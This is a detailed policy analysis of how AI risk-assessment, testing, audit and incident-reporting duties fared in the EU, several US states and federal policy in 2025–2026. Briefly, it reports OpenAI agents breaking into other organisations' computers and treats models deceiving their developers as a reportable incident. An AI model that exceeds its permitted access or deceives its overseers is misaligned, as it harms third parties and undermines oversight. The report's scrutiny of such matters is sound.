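Duties to assess and manage risk require a company to look for the harm its AI system could do and then reduce that harm, which costs much more than training staff. They apply to AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The EU has kept most of these duties but delayed their start by a year or more. Colorado repealed its version before anyone had to comply, a Texas lawmaker dropped similar duties from his bill, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill that contained them. In the United States, the main duties that remain are in a California privacy regulation and a White House memo on federal agencies' own AI.

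### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act assigns most of the work to the provider, such as a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants. The provider must do the following:

- Manage risk: identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the result, and repeat this for as long as the system is in use.
- Check data: make sure that training and test data are relevant and representative enough, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination.
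- Keep evidence: write technical documentation and build the system so that it logs its own operation.
- Prepare the deployer: supply instructions that state the system's limits, and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it.
- Meet a technical standard of quality: reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Organise the company: run a quality management system, with written procedures and named people responsible.
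- Assess conformity: check the system against all these requirements before sale, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules.
- Monitor: collect data on how the system performs after sale and correct problems.

For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies have a role mainly in biometric systems and in products that already need an independent check, such as many medical devices. Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Some, including public bodies and banks that score credit, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

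### The missing standards

The Act states these requirements in general terms. For example, it requires appropriate accuracy but does not set an acceptable error rate for a hiring tool or a method of measuring it. European product law fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical documents that standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority must treat the system as compliant on the points the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline.

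Standards are voluntary, so a provider could in principle have complied without them in August 2026. It would have had to devise its own tests, defend them to a national authority, and perhaps redo the work when the standards arrived. Some countries did not yet have such an authority. In recital 40, the European Union attributes the delay to late standards, guidance and national authorities, and concludes that keeping the original date was not worth the extra cost.

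The AI Omnibus therefore delayed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. It also delayed deployers' duties, including the fundamental rights assessment, to the same dates.

Late standards justified some delay. But the Commission was partly responsible for the problem, because the Act lets it write common specifications when standards are not ready, and those were late too.

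The delay also exempts more systems indefinitely, because those already on the market when the provider requirements take effect don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 will qualify for this exemption, whereas under the old date it would have had to meet the requirements from its first sale. Software changes often, so many of these exemptions will end early. Even so, providers have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even those that would make a tool fairer.

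### Why the legislators chose fixed dates

The Commission proposed that the duties for listed uses begin six months after it decided that adequate standards or other support were available, and the duties for products 12 months after. If it never made that decision, the duties would have begun on the two dates that are now law. The Council and Parliament both removed the link to the Commission's decision and kept those dates.

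The main reason for choosing a fixed date was legal certainty. Under the proposal, a provider might have learned in February 2027 that it had until August to comply, which is little time to retest a product and rewrite its documentation. A fixed date lets providers plan. It also takes the decision on when the duties begin away from the Commission, which had just asked for a postponement and whose own work partly determined whether companies were ready. Industry experts help to write the standards, so making the start date depend on them would have given some of the companies facing the duties influence over when those duties began.

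The fixed dates are the latest that the proposal allowed, so the duties can no longer start earlier. Under the proposal, the duties on hiring tools could have begun in mid-2027 if the standards had been ready by the end of 2026.

Fixed dates also do not guarantee that the standards will be ready. The recitals call on the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but the dates hold whether or not it succeeds. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin for listed uses. If the main standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same case for delay in 2027 that they made in 2025.

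### Narrower duties for products

For listed uses, the omnibus changed when the duties apply but barely changed their substance. One exception is that all small and medium-sized providers, not only the smallest, may now use a simplified quality management system. For products, lawmakers also changed which systems the duties cover.

AI inside a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. In the 2024 text, a component counted as a safety component if it had a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The omnibus defines a safety function as one that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and leaves the failure test unchanged.

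In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, while software that sends cars to the busiest floor does not, because its purpose is efficiency. The dispatch software would still be a safety component under the second test if a fault in it could make a car move with its doors open. The narrowing is therefore smaller than the recital's list of exclusions, from user assistance to automation, suggests. It will matter most for systems whose failure would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

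The Commission can narrow the product duties further. By 2 August 2027 it must identify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as a given AI Act requirement, and it may then limit that requirement for the products concerned. It may not lower the overall level of protection. Depending on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence, these limits could remove only duplicate paperwork or real safeguards too.

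The Commission must add requirements to the separate regulation on machinery, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. The list covers nearly all of the Act's duties for manufacturers but leaves out Article 26, which governs deployers. A factory that uses an AI-controlled press will still have to follow workplace safety law, but the AI Act will not require it to assign trained people to oversee the system.

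### What Colorado repealed

Colorado's 2024 Act was the closest American equivalent to the European rules. Its central duty would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people because of traits such as race, sex or age. A company that met the Act's more specific requirements would have earned a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care.

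Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, covers much the same decisions as the AI Act it replaced but removes that law's central duty and most of the related requirements. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describe what the old law required.

| Duty | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 | Fate |
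|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | None, though existing discrimination law still applies | Repealed |
| Risk programme | Deployers maintain one | None | Repealed |
| Impact assessment | Deployers assess high-risk uses | None | Repealed |
| Reports to the state | Tell the attorney general about known or foreseeable discrimination | None | Repealed |
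| Information for deployers | Developers describe purpose, training and known risks | Developers describe uses, training data, limits, and how to monitor the tool and review its output | Kept |
| Notice before a decision | Detailed notice, plus a general duty to disclose that people are dealing with AI | Notice that a tool will influence the decision, which a prominent public posting can satisfy | Narrowed |
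| Explanation after a bad outcome | Principal reasons, the AI's role, and the type and source of data | The decision and the tool's role within 30 days, with details of the data on request | Narrowed |
| Correction and appeal | Correct personal data, and appeal to a human where technically feasible | Correct personal data, and get human review where commercially reasonable | Kept |
| Records | Deployers keep their impact assessments | Developers and deployers keep proof of compliance for three years | Expanded |

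The law's scope widened in some ways and narrowed in others. Davis Polk points out that a decision now only has to relate to someone's access to a job, a loan or another covered service, whereas the 2024 Act required a material legal or similarly significant effect. But the new law has a long list of exclusions, including fraud prevention, advertising and tools that merely organise information for a human. It also exempts most healthcare organisations, except as employers.

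If a landlord rejects a tenant because of a low score from screening software, SB 26-189 requires the landlord to tell the tenant within 30 days that the software played a part. If the software relied on a record of an eviction that never happened, the tenant can have the record corrected but has no right to correct the score itself. The tenant can also ask for a human review, and the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The landlord can refuse only if a review would not be commercially reasonable.

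These are substantial rights, and they may help an applicant with a false eviction on her record more than an impact assessment she would never see. But an applicant can't tell from her own file whether the software gives systematically lower scores to Black applicants with accurate records. Someone has to compare results across many applicants, and SB 26-189 no longer requires anyone to do that. Discrimination law gives companies a reason to check, since the new law confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable in proportion to their fault and voids contract terms that shift that liability, but companies can still choose not to.

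### Assessments in privacy and insurance law

Some assessment duties survive in Colorado. The state's older privacy act requires a written assessment before profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact, though the act does not protect people acting as job applicants or employees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that, under the same act, a privacy notice must disclose whether anyone has evaluated a profiling system for accuracy, fairness or bias. Insurers must still maintain a risk management framework under a 2021 statute on discrimination by algorithms, so SB 26-189 treats them as compliant in their insurance business.

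California's privacy regulator also requires businesses, under the state's privacy law, to assess the risks before they use automated technology for significant decisions about people. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reports that California's rules on such technology begin to apply on 1 January 2027, the same day as SB 26-189, but have very different thresholds and reach only businesses that the privacy law covers. These cases suggest that a statute devoted to AI is more vulnerable to deregulation than a similar duty within an established body of law.

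### Who made the bargain

When Polis signed the 2024 Act, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked lawmakers to reduce the burden. Two attempts to rewrite it failed, and in August 2025 the legislature only delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. That October, Polis convened a work group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates, which proposed the new framework in March 2026.

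Liability was one of the difficult points. The text that Polis released in March made developers liable for discriminatory results when a customer used the tool as designed, and made the customer liable if it altered or misused the tool, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The final law kept that division and added a rule that vendors could not contract out of responsibility. It relieved businesses of the assessments and the general duty of care but kept explanations and appeals for consumers. The House approved the bill 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, LawFuel reports. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader who had sponsored the 2024 Act, also sponsored its replacement.

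### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act. xAI (2026) argued that the Act violated the First Amendment by making developers conform to the state's views on controversial topics. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April, objecting that the Act exempted algorithms designed to promote diversity or redress past discrimination. Three days later, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser.

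The lawsuit does not appear to have caused the repeal, because the work group had published its proposal before xAI sued and the governor had wanted changes for two years. The lawsuit and the federal intervention probably made lawmakers hurry, especially with the old law due to take effect in June. The replacement contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the exemption for diversity, which were the main targets of the legal challenge.

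The suit has nevertheless continued after the Act was replaced. The court's order also covers any law passed in the 2026 session to replace the Act, and bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Lawyers disagree about the deadline for that request. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the signing of SB 26-189 to reach 11 June. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), written before the signing, counted from the completion of the attorney general's rules, which could push the request into January 2027.

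*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case was still pending and enforcement still suspended on 8 October. The order does not change the 1 January start date. But only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, so if the order is still in place that day, companies will be legally required to send notices, but nobody will be able to penalise them for failing to.

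### How firmly Colorado will enforce what is left

Even without the order, enforcement may be light. The legislature gave the department of law $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it would need less than half of one extra employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks a fix is possible and the company has not broken the law knowingly or repeatedly.

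The detailed rules are still unfinished. Weiser's office published a draft in August, with standards for when a tool "materially influences" a decision and what a meaningful human review involves (Byte Back, 2026). After a revised draft in October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months to comply once the rules were final (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and the Chamber objected that this promise would not bind the attorney general later. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

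The Chamber still asked for a delay after the assessments were removed. Its complaint resembles the one in Europe, that companies will get detailed rules only shortly before they have to comply.

### Texas and Virginia

Two other states considered laws like Colorado's in 2025, and neither adopted duties to assess risk. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709 in December 2024. It would have required reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. In March 2025 he filed a much less demanding bill, HB 149, which the governor signed in June. For private companies, it mainly bans certain deliberate uses of AI.

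Texas's HB 149 forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. This gives companies less reason to test their systems, because an unintended skewed result carries less legal risk. Assessing and managing risk, which had been proposed as a duty, is now voluntary, but the law encourages it by giving a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while following a recognised risk framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

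Virginia's legislature narrowly passed HB 2094, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care from July 2026. Deployers would also have had to run risk programmes and complete impact assessments. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, arguing that it would burden smaller firms, discourage investment and duplicate laws that already protected consumers. A Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, succeeded him in January 2026, but lawmakers still held back that year, partly because of the federal threat to broadband money that MultiState described.

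The duties had never become law in Texas or Virginia, so neither case is a repeal. But the two cases show that local circumstances alone don't explain Colorado's retreat. Within little more than a year, a Republican bill author in Texas, a Republican governor in Virginia and a Democratic governor in Colorado all rejected or replaced much the same duties.

### Federal agencies kept theirs

The Trump administration kept many of these duties for federal agencies. In March 2024, under President Biden, the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10, which required agencies to test and assess AI that could affect people's rights or safety. President Trump ordered the office to revise the memo in January 2025. Its replacement, M-25-21, issued that April, kept the assessments.

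M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A tool that helps decide disability benefits would normally qualify. Before using it, an agency must test it in conditions close to real use and write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. Someone who did not build the system must review the assessment. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the people who operate it, and give those it harms a way to appeal. A companion memo on procurement, M-25-22, adds related requirements to contracts, so some private vendors must supply the information agencies need.

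The duty survived in a narrower form. The Biden memo had required agencies to look specifically for unfair effects on different groups, notify people whom a system had harmed, and let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. The Trump memo dropped these as separate duties but kept the core of testing and assessment binding. The duty is also easier to undo than a statute, since a future budget director could withdraw it with another memo.

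Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and the memo requires them to stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. It is unclear how many agencies complied. An agency's own leadership decides which systems count as high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the budget office. But it can avoid the practices without a waiver by deciding that a human official, rather than the software, is the principal basis for its decisions.

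## Have duties to test and audit the most capable models survived?

Federal agencies must still test the high-impact AI they use, but the companies that build the most capable models no longer have to report their test results to the federal government. President Trump ended that reporting duty on his first day back in office. California's governor had already vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits, and New York's legislators later cut the audit requirement from their bill. In July 2026, Illinois made audits a legal requirement, and less than three months later six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. The EU's testing duties stayed in place throughout.

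A test examines a model, for example by asking it for help with a biological weapon and having experts grade the answers. An audit checks whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, so a company that promised very little could pass an audit and still release a dangerous model.

### The federal reporting duty

President Biden created the reporting duty in October 2023 through *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold state laws later adopted, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and how they protected the finished model from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.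 The companies ran these tests themselves, and the order gave the government no power to block a release.

The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to compel these reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order. The duty had lasted less than 15 months, and Trump could end it without anyone else's agreement.

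Government experts could still test a model before its release, but only if the developer agreed. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

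The agreements went further than the order in one respect, because officials with access to a model can try tests the company didn't think of, rather than depending on the company's choice of tests. But a developer can decline to share a worrying model, just when the government would most need the information.

### California vetoes audits and settles for published plans

California's SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, was the first major state bill on frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and record their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and barred developers from releasing a model in some circumstances.

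Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models in risky uses. He did not object specifically to the audits. An expert group he convened later recommended more transparency and more third-party checking, and Senator Scott Wiener used its work in his next bill, SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, shortly before the final votes.

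SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, instead requires developers to publish two kinds of document. The first is a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. Large frontier developers must write and follow this plan, which explains how they decide that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what they do then, and how they protect the model from theft.

The second is a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. All frontier developers must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

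The safety plan must also cover the developer's use of third parties to assess risks. Latham & Watkins describes this as "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test either. If a developer promises in its plan to measure whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, it has to do so, but it chooses the test and the score that counts as dangerous.

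### New York's three versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a bill much like the one vetoed in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, required yearly audits, detailed records of tests, and safeguards against unreasonable risk. It also prohibited developers from releasing models that posed such a risk.

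The legislature passed a revised version in June. The New York State Senate's text of that version no longer included the audits, but it kept the test records, the safeguards and the bar on release. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendment, which repealed and replaced the original text, on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) finds that much of the replacement came from California, though several of New York's own provisions stayed.

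The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a safety plan and transparency reports like California's. It no longer requires safeguards as such or detailed records of tests, and it cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Outside researchers or state officials who suspect that a developer's test for biological risk was too easy need to see the questions and how the developer graded the answers, but the law now requires only summaries.

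New York kept some extra powers. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will register large developers and charge them for the cost of administering the law. The office can also write rules, and the New York State Senate's copy of the amendment lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Such rules could restore some of the lost detail about tests, but the office probably can't use this power to require audits.

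Published accounts disagree about whether New York requires an audit at all.

- Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the duties.
- Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that New York requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it.
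- Latham & Watkins find no audit requirement.

The statute supports Latham & Watkins. Neither the version that passed in June 2025 nor the amended version has an audit clause. The New York State Legislature's code lists the sections of the act as it will apply from 1 January 2027, and none is on audits. The other accounts probably rely on earlier drafts. Writers have continued to use old versions of this law. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still gave New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 people, although the amendment had lowered it to 50.

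### Illinois brings the audit back

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Most of it follows California and New York, but it also restores an audit requirement that New York had dropped and that had failed in California. Both the March 2025 draft of New York's RAISE and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the Senate passed, require a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". California's SB 1047 had contained much the same clause.

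The Illinois text also improved on the earlier clause, which had said little about who could be an auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

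Suppose a developer's safety plan states that the company will test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, and that a named executive must approve the release of any model that scores above a set threshold. The auditor would look for evidence that the tests took place, compare the scores with the threshold, and check that the executive approved the release and had the authority to refuse. If the company had skipped the tests for one model to meet a launch date, the report would have to describe and explain the deviation.

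But the company would still pass if the threshold was too high for any model to reach. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that an evaluator can confirm that a company did everything in its plan, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law a huge step forward and, as a next step, wanted outside experts to judge whether models were ready for release.

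The audit is a little broader than Wisor's remark suggests. It covers the act's whole section on safety plans, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor should therefore check whether the company's public claims about its models are true, as well as whether it followed its plan. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

There may not be enough suitable auditors by 2028. Latham & Watkins expect the requirements to shrink the pool, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Restrictions on access could also make audits harder. To protect secrets, a developer may limit note-taking and copying and make auditors work on its premises. These restrictions are sensible for a model that someone might steal, but a developer could also use them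 to slow an unwelcome audit.

Illinois also protected the audit against replacement by a weaker federal rule, though this does not protect the law from preemption. Developers may comply by following federal requirements that the state has approved, but the state may approve only those that include audits at least equivalent to its own.

| Bill | Safety plan | Test results | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
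| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Publish | Keep records that allow others to repeat the tests | Yearly from 2026 |
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Kept | Publish summaries instead | Dropped |
| New York RAISE, as introduced March 2025 | Publish | Keep records that allow others to repeat the tests | Yearly |
| New York RAISE, as passed June 2025 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| New York RAISE, as amended March 2026 | Kept | Publish summaries instead | Still absent |
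| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Kept, from 2028 | Publish summaries, in machine-readable form | Restored, yearly from 2028 |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of a wider move from transparency to verification. One state is weak evidence for that, though others have shown interest. Virginia's legislators considered a licensing system for outside verifiers in 2026 but ordered only a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The House draft on preemption, which became public in June, would go further than the Illinois law by having licensed verifiers assess every six months whether a developer's safety measures were adequate, as well as whether it had complied.

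### Which companies backed the bills

OpenAI, Google, Meta and trade groups such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days before it passed, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. The trade groups also opposed SB 53.

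The New York sponsors had to overcome "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms", according to Gounardes's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). A political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against the other sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. But OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law after Hochul secured her changes.

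In Illinois both companies supported the bill in the legislature, including its audits, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. TechNet objected specifically to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection has some force, because accountants have detailed standards that took decades to develop, while nobody has agreed on what an adequate test for loss of control looks like. It is weaker against the Illinois audit than against a stricter one, because the Illinois auditor mostly compares what a company did with what it wrote down.

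OpenAI opposed a bill requiring audits in 2024 but supported one, SB 315, in 2026. One likely reason is that SB 315 does not bar companies from releasing models, and its fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Another is that OpenAI had come to see similar state laws as a substitute for a federal one. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel", although she still thought the federal government was better placed to lead. If the second reason was the main one, OpenAI might not support audits in a state whose rules differed from the others'.

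### Washington's voluntary reviews

The Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because it could be used as a cyberweapon. On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets developers submit their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can look for national security risks. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reports. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

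PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the new review to Biden's requirement. Under both, the government learns about dangerous abilities from the developer, but Biden's order required every developer above the threshold to report, while participation under Trump's is voluntary. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the new order's goals.

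In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind the review and argued that the government should develop it transparently (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders cannot judge which tests officials run or what happens if a model does badly.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

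- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after a meeting with the administration in early December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to hold a first board review by then. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

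None of this binds the companies. A developer can ignore the June order without penalty, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but nobody has done so. The binding duties come from the states. California's already apply, New York's begin in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year after that.

The state laws may still give the promises some legal force. California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor could break those laws, even though the accord is voluntary.

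As written, the accord calls for more demanding audits than those in Illinois. The outside auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, as well as whether the company followed its plan. If the companies keep their word, the first auditors will start a year before any law requires an audit.

The arrangement's weakness is that auditors may not be independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring auditors to be competent and banning financial ties. It also makes developers publish a redacted report, while under the accord the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

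### Europe's duty to evaluate

The EU has required developers to test their most capable models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Omnibus left that duty in place. The duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European duty can cover more models than the American one because this threshold is a tenth of the American threshold.

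Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, and to carry out adversarial testing, which is much like red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the equipment it runs on from attack. The EU requires testing directly, whereas California requires a developer to follow a plan it wrote itself.

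The details are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each model. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

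The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, through its AI Office, on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can order the provider to reduce that risk, and can restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American authority has comparable powers over a frontier model.

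This duty has survived without a formal challenge. Dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, just before the rules for general-purpose models began, and the Commission refused. The Commission also did not propose weakening the evaluation duties in the omnibus, so Parliament and the Council did not have to defend them. The small firms whose complaints drove much of the omnibus had little reason to object, because few of them train models that these duties cover.

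The enforcement powers are also new. In the spring of 2026, the Commission negotiated with Anthropic for access to examine Mythos. It confirmed a deal on 1 June, two months before its powers to compel providers took effect. Providers of models already on the European market before August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

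## Have duties to report incidents survived?

Most duties to report incidents, which cover dangers that testing misses, have survived since 2025. A US federal order on reporting crashes of automated vehicles remains in force despite rumours of its repeal, the EU kept both of its reporting duties, and California, New York and Illinois adopted new ones for frontier models. The only duty lost outright was Colorado's requirement to tell the attorney general about algorithmic discrimination, which the state repealed before it took effect. But when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, it was doubtful whether any AI law required the company to report the break-ins.

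### What a reporting duty has to specify

A law on incident reports has to settle which events count, who must report them, to whom, how fast, and whether the public sees the report. The choice of events matters most, because even a 72-hour deadline is useless if the event does not count. An early report gives officials a chance to act, but the company may not yet know what happened. In Illinois, the deadline therefore starts to run only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU accepts an incomplete first report.

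| Rule | Who reports to whom | Must harm have occurred? | Does a model deceiving its developer count? | Deadline | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | Yes, except for deception | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No, only a yearly summary from 2027 |
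| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers to the new state office | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | No, only a yearly summary from 2029 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to a national authority or the AI Office | Yes, including breaches of fundamental rights | No | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | No |
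| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Office | Yes, though a voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Not by itself | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | No |
| Federal crash order | Vehicle makers and operators to the road safety regulator | Yes, a crash | Not applicable | 5 days, or the following month for minor crashes | Yes, mostly |
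| House draft on preemption | Frontier developers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No |

The New York and Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027, so California's was the only state duty in this group that applied in 2026.

### What counts as an incident in the states

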